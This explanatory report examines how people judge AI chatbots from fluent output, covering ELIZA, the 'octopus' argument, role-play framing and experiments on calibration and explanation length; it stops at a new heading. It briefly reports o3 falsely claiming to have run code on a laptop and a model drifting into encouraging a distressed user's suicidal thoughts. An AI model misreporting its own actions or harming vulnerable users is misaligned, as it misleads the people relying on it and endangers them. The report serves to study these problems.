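# Judging whether an AI product can be trusted when its fluent answers hide how it works

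## How AI products produce answers and what people read into them

In this report, an AI product is software that answers questions or carries out tasks in ordinary language. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known examples, and many companies sell similar customer-service agents, legal assistants and coding tools. All of them are built on a large language model, a program that has learned to produce text by training on an enormous body of examples. Their answers are nearly always grammatical and well organised, and most sound confident. People deciding whether to rely on such a product see its answers but almost nothing of the process that produces them, so they tend to judge the product by how its answers are worded.

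This habit works fairly well with other people, because someone who explains a tax rule clearly has usually understood it. But a language model can write an equally clear explanation of a tax rule that does not exist.

### One token at a time

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses all the text so far to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The surrounding program picks one, often by a random draw weighted by these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. This repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end of the answer.

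Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is". The model might give "Canberra" a probability of 0.92 and "Sydney" 0.05 (the figures are invented), with the rest spread over thousands of other tokens. Most runs continue with Canberra. About one in twenty continues with Sydney, and the sentence reads just as well. In symbols, for a prompt x and an answer of n tokens y₁ to yₙ:

P(y₁, …, yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

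The probability of each token depends on all the tokens before it, including those the model has just produced, so an early wrong token affects every later one. No step in this process checks whether the sentence is true.

The probabilities come from a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units joined by connections whose strengths are called "weights". According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey that over 100 experts helped to prepare, when the network makes a mistake in training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve the network's performance.

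A next-token predictor may still do more than parrot. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that accurate prediction can be demanding. To continue a worked solution to 347 × 28, a model needs some version of the procedure for long multiplication. How much of that procedure a given model has learned is an empirical question that can't be answered by describing the prediction loop.

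### From predictor to assistant

Training begins with pre-training, in which the model practises predicting what comes next in billions or trillions of examples, over weeks or months. The result is a base model, which will continue any document in the same manner. A base model is not yet an assistant, but a developer can prompt it to act like one. Marks and colleagues describe a method from 2021 that put fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's request, so that the most likely continuation was another helpful reply. Chat products still follow this pattern. They put the user's message into a dialogue template, and the model completes the assistant's part.

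Developers then change the model's weights in post-training. They train it further on selected examples and use reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. Rewards based on human preferences push the model toward what raters like, which may well include a pleasant manner. When a program can check the result, as in mathematics and coding, the reward favours correct answers.

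Many recent models also write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before they answer. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until someone grinds it and stays dry until it drowns. Two models gave equally well-written replies. The one without this step answered "sugar cube", justified the answer line by line and added that it fitted nicely. The one with it considered a pencil and a candle before settling on a coffee bean.

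Post-training also gives the assistant its recognisable manner. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) tested how firmly that manner is fixed. They told three models with public weights to play 275 roles and recorded the activity inside the network for each. The activity varied most along a dimension running from ghosts and bards to reviewers and consultants, with the default assistant close to the reviewers and consultants. The assistant is thus one of many characters the model can produce, and they conclude that post-training ties the model to it only loosely. Coding questions kept the models in the assistant character. Emotional disclosures and pressure to reflect on their own workings moved them away from it, and in one conversation with a simulated user in distress, a model ended up encouraging suicidal thoughts. The three models are well behind the leading products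 of late 2026, which may drift by a different amount.

### What the product adds

Customers always use a model through a product built around it. GPT-5, for instance, is a model, while ChatGPT is a product that combines several models of different sizes with a chat interface, content processing, web access and links to other applications. The product typically places the operator's instructions, called the "system prompt", before the user's message. It may also search the web or a company's files and add what it finds to the model's input. Filters can block a question or an answer, and tools can run code. Software known as scaffolding lets the model work as an agent that plans, keeps notes and acts on other systems.

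Much of this is hidden from users, so simple inferences about the product are risky. A correct answer may come entirely from a page the search tool retrieved, and a refusal may come from a filter rather than the model. Two answers from the same product may come from different models. The developer can also replace parts of the product without changing its name.

In one experiment, changing only a model's hidden instructions about doubled how often people took it for human. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, had judges chat for five minutes with a human and a machine side by side and then say which was the human. When GPT-4.5 had little more than an instruction to pass as human, judges picked it as the human in 36% of games. When it was also told to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and writes in slang, they picked it in 73%,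 more often than they picked the real people it competed with. Judges most often gave linguistic style as their reason, and much less often knowledge or reasoning.

### Why the output does not reveal the mechanism

The mechanism is the process inside a system that produces its output. If a product correctly answers the earlier multiplication with 9,716, the digits may come from a learned procedure, a copy of the same problem in the training data, a calculator tool or chance. The text on the screen is identical in every case. To tell the cases apart, someone has to vary the question and see how the answer changes, or examine the system's internals.

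Developers are better placed than users to explain a model's answers, though by less than one might expect. They know the network's design and the training data, and they can inspect every weight, but no one wrote the rules that the weights embody. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, describes assistants as "grown" through training rather than programmed like normal software. A developer who wants to know why a model gave a certain answer must experiment on it, as Lu and colleagues did, because she can learn no more from rereading the answer than a user can. Outsiders have even less to go on, because many developers publish little about how they build and test their most advanced models.

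Asking the model to explain its answer doesn't help much either, since the same process produces both the explanation and the answer. Marks and colleagues cite tests in which OpenAI's model o3 reported that it had run code on its own MacBook Pro and miscopied a number from the screen, although it had no laptop. They think the model draws on the human characters in its training text when it fills in the assistant's part, but they are unsure how complete that theory is.

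### Terms

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | How smooth, well formed and easy to read a text is, whether or not it is true | The sugar-cube answer reads as well as the coffee-bean answer. |
| Performance | What a system did on particular tasks under particular conditions | A model gets 45 of 50 questions right on last year's accounting exam. |
| Competence | The underlying capacity that would make a system succeed across a whole class of tasks | The same model would do as well on new questions in unfamiliar wording. |
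| Character | A system's stable tendencies of conduct across situations | An assistant admits that it has no source, to friendly and hostile users alike. |
| Over-ascription | Crediting a system with a capacity or trait it lacks | A user takes a stock phrase of sympathy as a sign of concern. |
| Under-ascription | Denying a system a capacity or trait it has | A manager sees a model miscount the chairs in a photograph and wrongly concludes that it cannot write software. |
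| Hallucination | False or invented content that a model presents as fact | o3 reports a copying mistake on a laptop that does not exist. |

Anyone can observe an AI product's fluency and performance, but its competence and character always have to be inferred. Readers can credit the product with too much of either (over-ascription) or too little (under-ascription). These are errors in the reader's beliefs, while hallucination is an error in the text, and either kind can occur without the other. A lawyer who spots an invented citation may still believe that the product can do legal research.

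### ELIZA

The classic case of over-ascription is sixty years old. Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, described a program that he had written at MIT and that held typed conversations in English. ELIZA looked for keywords in the user's sentence and applied a rule attached to the keyword. One of his illustrations uses the sentence "It seems that you hate me". The template (0 YOU 0 ME), in which 0 stands for any number of words, cuts the sentence into four parts:

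1. It seems that
2. you
3. hate
4. me

The matching rule for the reply is (WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU). It drops the first part, puts the third part where the 3 stands, and yields "What makes you think I hate you". The meaning of the third part doesn't affect the reply, so "It seems that you vulcanise me" would produce "What makes you think I vulcanise you".

When ELIZA found no keyword, it printed a stock remark such as "Please go on" or reworked something the user had typed earlier. In the dialogue that Weizenbaum published, a woman who has been talking about her father types "Bullies". The program asks whether this has anything to do with her boyfriend making her come to the session. The question seems the most perceptive line in the conversation, but ELIZA printed it because "Bullies" contained no keyword, so it reused her earlier remark about her boyfriend.

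The best-known set of rules imitated a psychotherapist who mostly repeats the patient's words back. Weizenbaum chose this setting because a therapist can appear to know almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a purpose in saying it. Weizenbaum noted that the patient supplies the knowledge and insight that the therapist seems to have.

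Weizenbaum reported that some subjects were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human. He later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him build the program for months, typed a few sentences to it and then asked him to leave the room. He concluded that short exposure to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". The tendency to read more understanding into a computer's words than they warrant became known as the ELIZA effect.

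This evidence is thin. Weizenbaum didn't say how many subjects resisted correction, and the secretary's story rests mainly on his own account. A person may also want privacy for what she types without believing that the machine understands it. Berry and Ciston (2024) searched the archives and found that the dialogue changed between versions, with signs that someone had tidied it for publication. The program's side of the dialogue is better supported. *ELIZA Reanimated* (2025) describes how the restored original program followed the 1966 dialogue except in two places. The evidence still lacks a controlled study of the users. In *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, Shrager (2024) argues that Weizenbaum built ELIZA as a platform for such research, and notes that he outlined the experiments but never ran them. The ELIZA effect is therefore best treated as a claimed tendency whose early support was anecdotal.

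Later data do not support the strong version. In Jones and Bergen's games, judges took ELIZA for the human 23% of the time, well below chance. This measures only whether people mistake the program for a human, which is narrower than the ELIZA effect, since the secretary knew she was typing to a machine. GPT-4o, with minimal instructions, scored 21%, so the judges' verdicts did not reflect how much more capable it is than ELIZA.

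Weizenbaum also described the opposite error. Once someone explains a program's inner workings, he wrote, "its magic crumbles away", and the observer moves it from the shelf for intelligent things to the shelf for curios. ELIZA may belong there, although Berry, Ciston and colleagues (2025) think its design was better than people remember. Dismissing a modern system this way is risky. In his paper, for example, Shrager notes that language models work token by token, without an explicit representation of meaning, and concludes from this that they are "essentially as lost as ELIZA" once a conversation takes a new direction.

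### Where systems stand in late 2026

That verdict is wrong about current systems. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated that AI agents could reliably complete coding tasks that take a programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. As of December, the strongest systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have proved theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove for decades.

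AI products also fail at tasks where a person of similar ability would not. Bengio and colleagues call this pattern "jagged", and their examples included counting objects in an image and recovering from basic errors in a long piece of work. Specific examples go out of date within months, but the unevenness has persisted. In people, certain abilities go together, so anyone who can prove a hard theorem can be trusted to count chairs. An observer who expects the same of an AI product will credit it with too much ability after seeing it prove a theorem and too little after seeing it miscount.

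### The decisions at stake

Weizenbaum observed in 1966 that people were making important decisions in response to computer output, and that whoever was responsible had to keep judging how far to believe it. That judgement depends on the decision being made.

A user who accepts an answer needs only that answer to be right, and can sometimes check it. An organisation that buys a product needs it to perform the organisation's own tasks competently for months, but often has little more to go by than a demonstration in which the seller may have chosen both the questions and the hidden instructions. The deployer, the organisation that puts the product to use, faces the hardest judgement when it considers removing a human check. It needs to know how often the system is wrong, whether its wrong answers look any different from its right ones, and whether it will behave the same way with unusual users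 or after the next update. Once the check is gone, errors that a reviewer would have caught reach customers or patients. David Berry's 2023 article *The Limits of Computation* quotes a warning from Weizenbaum that applies here, that no human is any longer responsible for "what the machine says", and so no one has a basis for challenging it.

Under-ascription, or crediting a product with too little ability, also leads to mistakes in the same decisions. The user does by hand what the product would have done correctly, and the buyer turns down a tool that works. A deployer who wrongly believes that a system cannot write working attack code, or cannot act on its own over many steps, may also give it access to files and networks that no one would have given a system known to do both.

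## Arguments about inferring understanding from conversation

Someone who concludes from a conversation that a chatbot understands her is inferring an ability from text. Linguists and philosophers disagree about when that inference is sound, and about whether words such as "knows" and "believes" belong in descriptions of these systems. Many decisions about AI products do not depend on these questions, though some do.

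### The octopus

The best-known argument against the inference comes from Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding). The paper defines form as the observable part of language, such as marks on paper, bytes or movements of the mouth. It defines meaning as the relation between a form and what a speaker intends to communicate with it, which is usually about something outside language. This relation is M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is an intent that someone can use e to convey. Understanding e means recovering i from it.

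In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an undersea telegraph cable. An octopus, O, taps the cable. O has never seen the islands and starts with no English, but it is extremely good at statistical patterns, and in time it can predict how B will answer A. Then O cuts the cable and replies in B's place. A sends three kinds of message:

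1. She chats about her day. O does well, because small talk only has to hang together.
2. She sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks for B's experiences with it. O doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refer to, but B used to answer similar messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so O sends that. A may well be satisfied.
3. A bear attacks her, and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. A useful reply has to connect the words with actual sticks and bears, and O has no way to do so.

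Bender and Koller conclude that a system that learns only from form cannot learn meaning, however much text it gets. In their thought experiment, an octopus learns the patterns in two people's messages and then impersonates one of them. When the other person sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus replies with praise it doesn't understand. She reads meaning into the reply because people who write English sentences normally intend something by them, and she assumes the sender does too. ELIZA's users read meaning into that program's replies in the same way.

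Bender and Koller also tried the bear question on GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI, which produced "You're not going to get away with this!" Its completions of "Three plus five equals" included seven, six and ten, and they argued that no pure language model could do such sums. Today's assistants handle both prompts easily.

The performance of today's assistants doesn't refute Bender and Koller's argument that a system can't learn meaning from form alone, because these assistants learn from more than form. Bender and Koller allowed in 2020 that a system could learn some meaning if its training text came with images or other links to the world. They also argued that a model that has read all the Java code on GitHub, but has never seen any of it run, should be unable to work out what a program will do. But some of that code consists of tests that state the correct output for a given input, and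 they agreed that a learner able to interpret these tests would have part of what it needs. Post-training now adds human ratings and program-checked answers, and many models also train on images. So even if the argument is sound, it applies to a text-only base model and not to the products people buy.

The argument also depends on its definition of meaning. In their September 2026 review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues note that under rival theories a word's meaning lies in its relations to other words, which text contains. They also describe an experiment in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a model only on the moves of the board game Othello. The model developed an internal representation of the board, and its moves changed when the researchers altered that representation. Learning from form can therefore produce a working model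 of what the form describes, at least for a small closed world. Freire and colleagues don't think this amounts to knowledge in the human sense.

Bender and Koller argued that if a program learned to translate accurately from unmatched texts in two languages, accurate translation would not require understanding. A customer who needs translations could agree with them and still buy the program, because it could be useful without understanding in their sense.

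Their point about A holds whichever theory of meaning is correct. Praise for the catapult would have read the same whether it came from B or O, so it gave A no reason to think anyone had understood her instructions. A buyer is in the same position if they test a product with questions that any agreeable reply would satisfy.

### Knowing, believing and playing a part

In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Murray Shanahan (2022) of Imperial College London examines the words people use to describe AI. He imagines that Alice asks her friend Bob which country lies south of Rwanda, and he says Burundi. She then asks BOT, a simple chatbot, and gets the same answer. Although people would naturally say that both knew the answer, only Bob understands that Alice is asking and what she wants to find out, and only he could look at a map or change his mind. Alice has really asked BOT which words are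 likely to come next.

Shanahan advises people to keep reminding themselves how these systems work before they describe them with words like "knows". He wants people who are deciding whether to trust a system to avoid crediting it with capacities it lacks, but also to make use of the ones it has.

In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) asks when the word "belief" fits an AI system without caveats. He denies having meant, as some readers thought, that a next-token predictor can never have beliefs. He thinks the word fits better as a system becomes more able to find things out and adjust. A bare model only outputs probabilities. A simple chatbot can discuss whether a pot is full of water but can't look. Vision, web search, the ability to run code and finally a robot body each bring a system closer to the situations in which people ordinarily talk of belief.

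Many products have moved a long way in that direction since 2022. A coding agent that runs a program, reads the error message and rewrites the faulty line changes what it does in response to what it finds. The model inside still only predicts the next token, but knowing this helps little in judging what the whole product can do.

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, suggest treating the chatbot as playing a character, so that we can keep the everyday words without taking them literally. Their main illustration is the game of twenty questions. A player asks the chatbot to think of an object, asks yes-or-no questions about it and eventually gives up. The chatbot then names an object that fits all its answers. If the player regenerates that reply, the chatbot sometimes names a different object that fits just as well. A person with an object in mind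 could not do this. Shanahan and colleagues infer that the chatbot never chose an object, and that it likewise never commits to one character but keeps a range of them open, which the conversation narrows. They add that a hidden note would be enough to fix the object. Models that write out a chain of thought can now make such a note.

The role-play account can predict particular errors. Suppose a model's training ended before Argentina won the football World Cup in 2022, and the product can't search the web. It may name France, the 2018 winner, as champion. A person who did so would have a false belief, but on this account the model is playing someone who was well informed before the 2022 final. One should therefore expect the same kind of mistake about later events.

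The role-play view also discourages users from treating a chatbot's threat or declaration of love as an expression of its true self, since Shanahan and colleagues hold that it has no such self. They concede that once a chatbot can send email, the difference between playing an agent that acts for itself and being one begins to look unimportant, because the email affects its recipient in the same way.

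### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that mental vocabulary is justified because it helps us predict behaviour. Taking the "intentional stance" towards a system means treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires and predicting its behaviour from them. In his example, it is much easier to predict a chess program's next move by supposing that the program "wants" to protect its queen than by tracing the computation.

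Philosophers describe Dennett's intentional stance in two ways. Freire and colleagues present it as a useful strategy that implies nothing about whether a system really has beliefs. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) groups Dennett with Donald Davidson, for whom having beliefs is just behaving in ways that are rational given those beliefs. Someone deciding whether to rely on a product doesn't need to choose between these readings, because on either one the description "it believes X" is justified if it predicts what the system will do, including in situations nobody has tried yet.

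Shanahan accepts words like "knows" and "understands" as shorthand when people talk about AI. Saying that a watch "doesn't realise" the clocks have changed is harmless because nobody asks the watch to get it right next time. People do ask that of chatbots, so the same shorthand can mislead them.

Chatbots also pass Dennett's test less easily than chess programs do. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adopts his approach and identifies two obstacles. What a model seems to believe changes easily with context, and models readily treat the description of a situation as an instruction to play a part in it. Suppose an assistant tells a manager that a contract renews in March. In another conversation, her colleague remarks that renewals always fall in June, and the assistant tells him that the contract renews in June. Assuming that the assistant believes the contract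 renews in March would have predicted its answer to the manager but not its answer to her colleague.

Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, analysed hundreds of thousands of research articles and found that human-like terms were common in work on language models and becoming more so. They grant that these terms are often useful, but *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) gives an example of one that implies more than the result supports. For the paper "Language models often know when they are being evaluated", researchers showed models transcripts and asked whether each came from an evaluation. The models answered correctly more often than chance. Someone who reads only the title may conclude that models notice unprompted that they are being tested and behave differently as a result, but showing that would take another experiment.

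### Five ways of deciding whether to believe a source

Dennett's test requires watching a system across many situations, which a user with only one answer can't do. In *On trusting chatbots* (2025), Magnus, a philosopher at the University at Albany, examines five methods people use to judge claims they find online and argues that none of them works on chatbots.

The first is authority, where people believe a claim because it comes from an established source. Magnus argues that a chatbot can't be such a source because it has a model of discourse but no model of the world, and so it produces true and false sentences in the same way. This is his least convincing argument. He discusses the Othello experiment and answers that a chatbot's training mixes records of games with everything else people have written about Othello, including Shakespeare's play. That is a reason to expect more mistakes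 from a chatbot than from a specialised program, but it doesn't show that the chatbot models only words.

Readers also judge a text by its style, for instance by whether an article sounds like a physicist wrote it. Magnus rejects this method for chatbots because they can write like experts without the knowledge that people who write that way usually have. For example, a chatbot can clearly explain a tax rule that doesn't exist.

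Implausible content is still a good reason to reject a chatbot's claim. ChatGPT told Magnus that the "James–Rudner–Douglas thesis" was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis, which anyone can tell is wrong without knowing what the thesis is. Accepting a claim because it sounds right is riskier, since a person who is guessing will often say so, while a chatbot can present a guess in the same tone as a fact.

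A more careful reader tests the source on something she already knows. Magnus calls this calibration, though AI researchers use the word for the match between confidence and accuracy. The test works with most sources because it would be a strange coincidence if their reliability ended exactly where the reader's knowledge does. But that could happen with ChatGPT. It could explain the argument from inductive risk, a much-discussed topic in the philosophy of science, quite well and then be flatly wrong about the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, a related but obscure idea. It said it had no information about the thesis when asked at the start of a conversation, but produced several paragraphs when asked after a discussion of inductive risk.

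The last method is to compare several sources. Magnus thinks that asking several chatbots, or asking one chatbot several times, adds little, and that a reader who goes on to consult other sources may not need the chatbot at all. He probably undervalues repetition. In the game of twenty questions, a second reply showed that the chatbot had never settled on an object. An answer that changes when the user asks again is also a warning sign. Consistent answers prove little, however, because a model can make the same mistake every time.

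Magnus's tests used ChatGPT 3.5 in 2023, and he doesn't claim to have proved that nobody can trust a chatbot. Many products now link to their sources, so the reader can open the page and judge its authority in the usual way. His argument also concerns a person judging a single claim. He doubts that a general error rate for chatbots would mean much, since errors vary with the product, the version, the topic and the wording of the question. An organisation can reduce that variation by testing one version of one product on its own questions, in the words its customers use, which gives it evidence that an individual reader doesn't have.

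### Judging models by human standards

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, argue that efforts to avoid crediting language models with too much competence have encouraged researchers to credit them with too little. They define competence as a system's capacity to succeed at a task under ideal conditions. A student who cheats performs well without competence, and a nervous student may fail despite having it. Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers who study language models consider the first possibility but overlook the second.

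They call this "auxiliary oversight", the assumption that a failed test always shows a missing capacity. Several things can make a capable model fail:

- **The test may demand an extra skill.** A researcher can ask a model which is better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", or can compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the two sentences. Hu and Frank found that the comparison often gave better results, since the question also tests whether the model can report a judgement about grammar.
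- **People may get more help.** In one study people beat language models on sentences with clauses nested inside each other, but only the people had received training and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.
- **The model may have too little computation.** An experimental model had to fill the gap in a sentence about someone making lamps from glow sticks in jars, who "had to get larger jars because the ___ were too big". After a few internal steps it favoured "jars". With more steps it switched to "glow sticks".
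- **Another process may interfere.** A small network can learn a general method for a type of addition and still get sums wrong, because answers it memorised earlier get in the way.

Their second bias, "mechanistic chauvinism", is dismissing a successful method because people don't use it. Competence depends on whether the method works on new cases. A model that adds by a general procedure is therefore competent even if no human adds that way, whereas one that has memorised a huge table of sums is not, since it fails on any sum outside the table. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes the related double standard of expecting near-perfect accuracy from models while excusing people's slips.

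Millière and Rathkopf argue that human abilities are a good starting point but should not be a requirement. They are responding to the possible objection that models should have to match humans because humans are the only undisputed example of thinking in language.

Appealing to "ideal conditions" to defend a model could excuse almost any failure. Lewis and Mitchell gave models letter puzzles that used a shuffled alphabet, saw their scores fall, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting, which language models did badly without tools. A defender can always suggest another such obstacle, so the defence should be treated as a prediction. It can be tested by removing the obstacle, for instance by giving the model a tool that counts, and seeing whether the failure disappears.

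How much a model's hidden abilities matter depends on the decision. A clinic that wants help with patients' letters needs good performance on the letters it receives, and gains nothing from abilities those letters never bring out. But someone deciding whether to give an agent access to a payment system has to consider what it could do under favourable conditions. Failing a test is weak reassurance that the agent lacks an ability, because the next user may phrase the request better or allow it more time.

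### Which decisions need an answer

Shanahan explains that people can trust a theorem prover, a conventional program that derives conclusions, because each step of its computation follows a valid rule of logic. A language model that imitates arguments offers no such guarantee, and he concludes that fully trusting one would require finding a logically reliable mechanism inside it.

If a model writes a proof in a formal language, a separate program can check every step and reject the proof if one fails. People then rely on the checker, so they don't need to judge whether the model understood the proof or found it by chance. They still have to make sure that the formal statement expresses the theorem they wanted.

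Most advice has no such checker. If a chatbot tells a shop owner she needn't register for a tax, and she acts on it without asking anyone else, she depends entirely on the process that produced the answer. *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) gives the example of a chatbot that says a parcel will arrive within three to five business days, although it has no access to shipping records. One can call that claim unjustified without deciding whether a language model can know anything.

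Many tasks fall between a proof, which can be checked completely, and advice that is taken unchecked. Code that passes its tests is reliable in the cases the tests cover. A quotation takes a minute to look up, while a summary of a long case file may take as long to check as to write. The harder an answer is to check, the more the decision to trust it has to rest on evidence about the system itself, and the more it matters which capacity that evidence supports.

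For this reason, Freire and colleagues recommend describing capacities one at a time. They treat agency, consciousness, knowledge, reasoning and moral competence as separate questions, each needing its own evidence. One study they cite suggests that people's trust also varies with which capacity they attribute to an AI. Participants who credited ChatGPT with more intelligence were more likely to take its advice, but those who credited it with consciousness were not. The study doesn't show that these beliefs caused participants to take or reject the advice.

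The review acknowledges that few of the studies it covers varied human-like wording or design directly, so their effect is hard to estimate. Its doubts about reasoning rest mostly on research from 2024 and 2025, which recent mathematical results have superseded. But a description that treats each capacity separately is easy to correct, because a new finding about reasoning changes only the entry for reasoning.

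An insurer could apply this to an assistant that is supposed to "understand" its policies. It could measure how often the assistant finds the clause that governs a claim and, separately, how often it reports that no clause applies when none does. A product might be excellent at the first and poor at the second, and would then approve or refuse claims based on irrelevant clauses.

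## Experiments on how style changes what readers believe

Researchers now use modern chatbots to run the kind of controlled experiments that no one ran on ELIZA. They vary one feature of a language model's answers, such as length or friendliness, and measure what people believe after reading them. They assign the versions at random, so a clear difference in belief most likely comes from the feature that varied.

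### Calibration and discrimination

A reader can trust a chatbot's answers too much overall, which is poor calibration, and she can also fail to tell correct answers from incorrect ones, which is poor discrimination. She is well calibrated if her confidence matches the share of answers that are correct. For example, if she gives each of a hundred answers a 70% chance of being right, about seventy should be right.

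Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured each with a standard formula. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into bins according to the reader's confidence in them, then compares confidence with accuracy in each bin:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) × |conf(Bₘ) − acc(Bₘ)|

N is the number of answers, |Bₘ| is the number in bin m, conf(Bₘ) is the average confidence in that bin, and acc(Bₘ) is the share of its answers that are correct. A perfectly calibrated reader scores 0, and too much or too little confidence raises the error.

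The area under the curve (AUC) measures discrimination. It takes every possible pair of one correct and one incorrect answer, and gives the share of pairs in which the reader had more confidence in the correct one:

AUC = (1 / (N₊ × N₋)) × Σᵢ Σⱼ I(Cᵢ > Cⱼ)

N₊ and N₋ are the numbers of correct and incorrect answers, Cᵢ is the confidence in correct answer i, and Cⱼ is the confidence in incorrect answer j. I is 1 if Cᵢ is higher than Cⱼ, 0 if it is lower, and by the usual convention one half if they are tied. The score is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination.

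Suppose a reader is 90% confident in each of five answers, three of which are right, and 70% confident in each of five others, two of which are right.

- **ECE:** Her confidence is too high by 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 in one bin and by 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3 in the other. Each bin holds half the answers, so ECE = 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.3.
- **AUC:** Five correct and five incorrect answers make 25 pairs. The correct answer has the higher rating in 9 pairs, the ratings tie in 12, and the incorrect answer has the higher rating in 4. So AUC = (9 + 6) / 25 = 0.6.

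If she takes 30 points off every rating, her ECE falls to 0, but her AUC stays at 0.6 because the order of the ratings hasn't changed. Becoming more sceptical of everything can fix a reader's calibration, but it doesn't help her decide which answers to check.

### What readers learn from an explanation

Steyvers and colleagues showed 301 people in the United States forty questions each, with a model's answer to every question and usually an explanation. Participants estimated the probability that each answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2 had answered multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and a small version of GPT-4o had answered trivia questions.

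The researchers also recorded each model's internal confidence, which participants never saw. For multiple-choice questions, this was the probability the model assigned to its chosen option. For trivia questions, they asked the model whether its own answer was true or false and used the probability it assigned to "true".

| Model | Measure | Model's internal confidence | Readers, default explanations | Readers, wording matched to the model's confidence |
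|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | ECE | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| GPT-3.5 | AUC | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| PaLM2 | ECE | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| PaLM2 | AUC | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o | ECE | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| GPT-4o | AUC | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

Readers given the models' default explanations did only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models' internal probabilities separated right from wrong answers much better, so the system contained information about which answers were doubtful, but it didn't reach the reader.

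The calibration results are less uniform. Readers were far too confident about the multiple-choice answers, but their calibration error on trivia was close to the model's. The choice of questions also inflated the overconfidence. Steyvers and colleagues wanted an even spread of model confidence, so they included many more doubtful answers than a user would normally see. GPT-4o got 85% of a sample of 5,000 trivia questions right, but only 63% of the ones shown to participants. A participant who expected the usual 85% would have looked overconfident. Readers' poor discrimination is harder to explain this way, because discrimination doesn't depend on the overall level of trust.

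People who thought they knew a subject well were no better at judging the answers. But most participants had no specialist knowledge, and real experts might do better.

All three models are obsolete, and current products answer far more of these questions correctly. But the finding is about readers, who could learn little about whether an answer was right from a well-written explanation. Making fewer errors doesn't make the remaining ones easier to spot.

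### Longer answers and surer wording

In a second set of experiments, with 179 of the 301 participants, Steyvers and colleagues varied the confidence stated in the model's explanations ("not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure") and used three lengths for each level. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while the shortest version gave only the answer and the stated confidence.

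Readers were more confident in the short explanations than in the bare statements, and most confident in the long ones. The extra text didn't help them tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements, a difference well within the noise.

One of the questions shows why an explanation can be a poor guide. GPT-3.5 was asked what two carts have in common after a moving one hits a stationary one and sticks to it. It correctly chose velocity, but its short "sure" explanation gave the false reason that velocity is conserved in collisions, when the conserved quantity is momentum. The explanation would have convinced a reader who knew no physics, and might have led a reader who knew some to reject a correct answer.

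Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why models write overly convincing explanations. People tend to prefer long, detailed explanations, so training on human ratings may encourage them. A model that has already stated an answer may also produce whatever text fits it. The experiment's prompt encouraged this by giving the model its answer and asking for an explanation. Models that reason before they answer may behave differently, but a user who asks "why?" after getting an answer is making much the same request as that prompt.

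Readers trusted answers worded "I am not sure" much less than those worded "I am sure". The researchers therefore worked out what would happen if the wording followed the model's internal confidence. For GPT-3.5, the wording would be "not sure" at probabilities up to 0.65, "somewhat sure" up to 0.75 and "sure" above that. The researchers applied this rule after the fact, by keeping only the ratings for which the participant happened to have seen the wording the rule called for. Both measures improved for all three models.

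These gains are somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the cut-off points that worked best on the same data. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, the AUC for GPT-3.5 was 0.65 rather than 0.69, still above the 0.59 for default explanations. A further experiment with 81 people and more varied wording gave similar results. The method also requires the model's internal confidence to track accuracy reasonably well, as it did for these models.

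Judging the model's answers better did not help participants make better decisions. On the multiple-choice questions, participants chose their own answer after seeing the model's, and they agreed with it 82% of the time. When they changed its answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right 39% of the time. Matching the wording to the model's confidence didn't raise their accuracy, because people who learned that an answer was doubtful had no better answer to replace it with. An organisation that adopts such wording will benefit only if staff who read "I am not sure" can look up the answer or pass the question to someone who knows.

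### Confident wording in other languages

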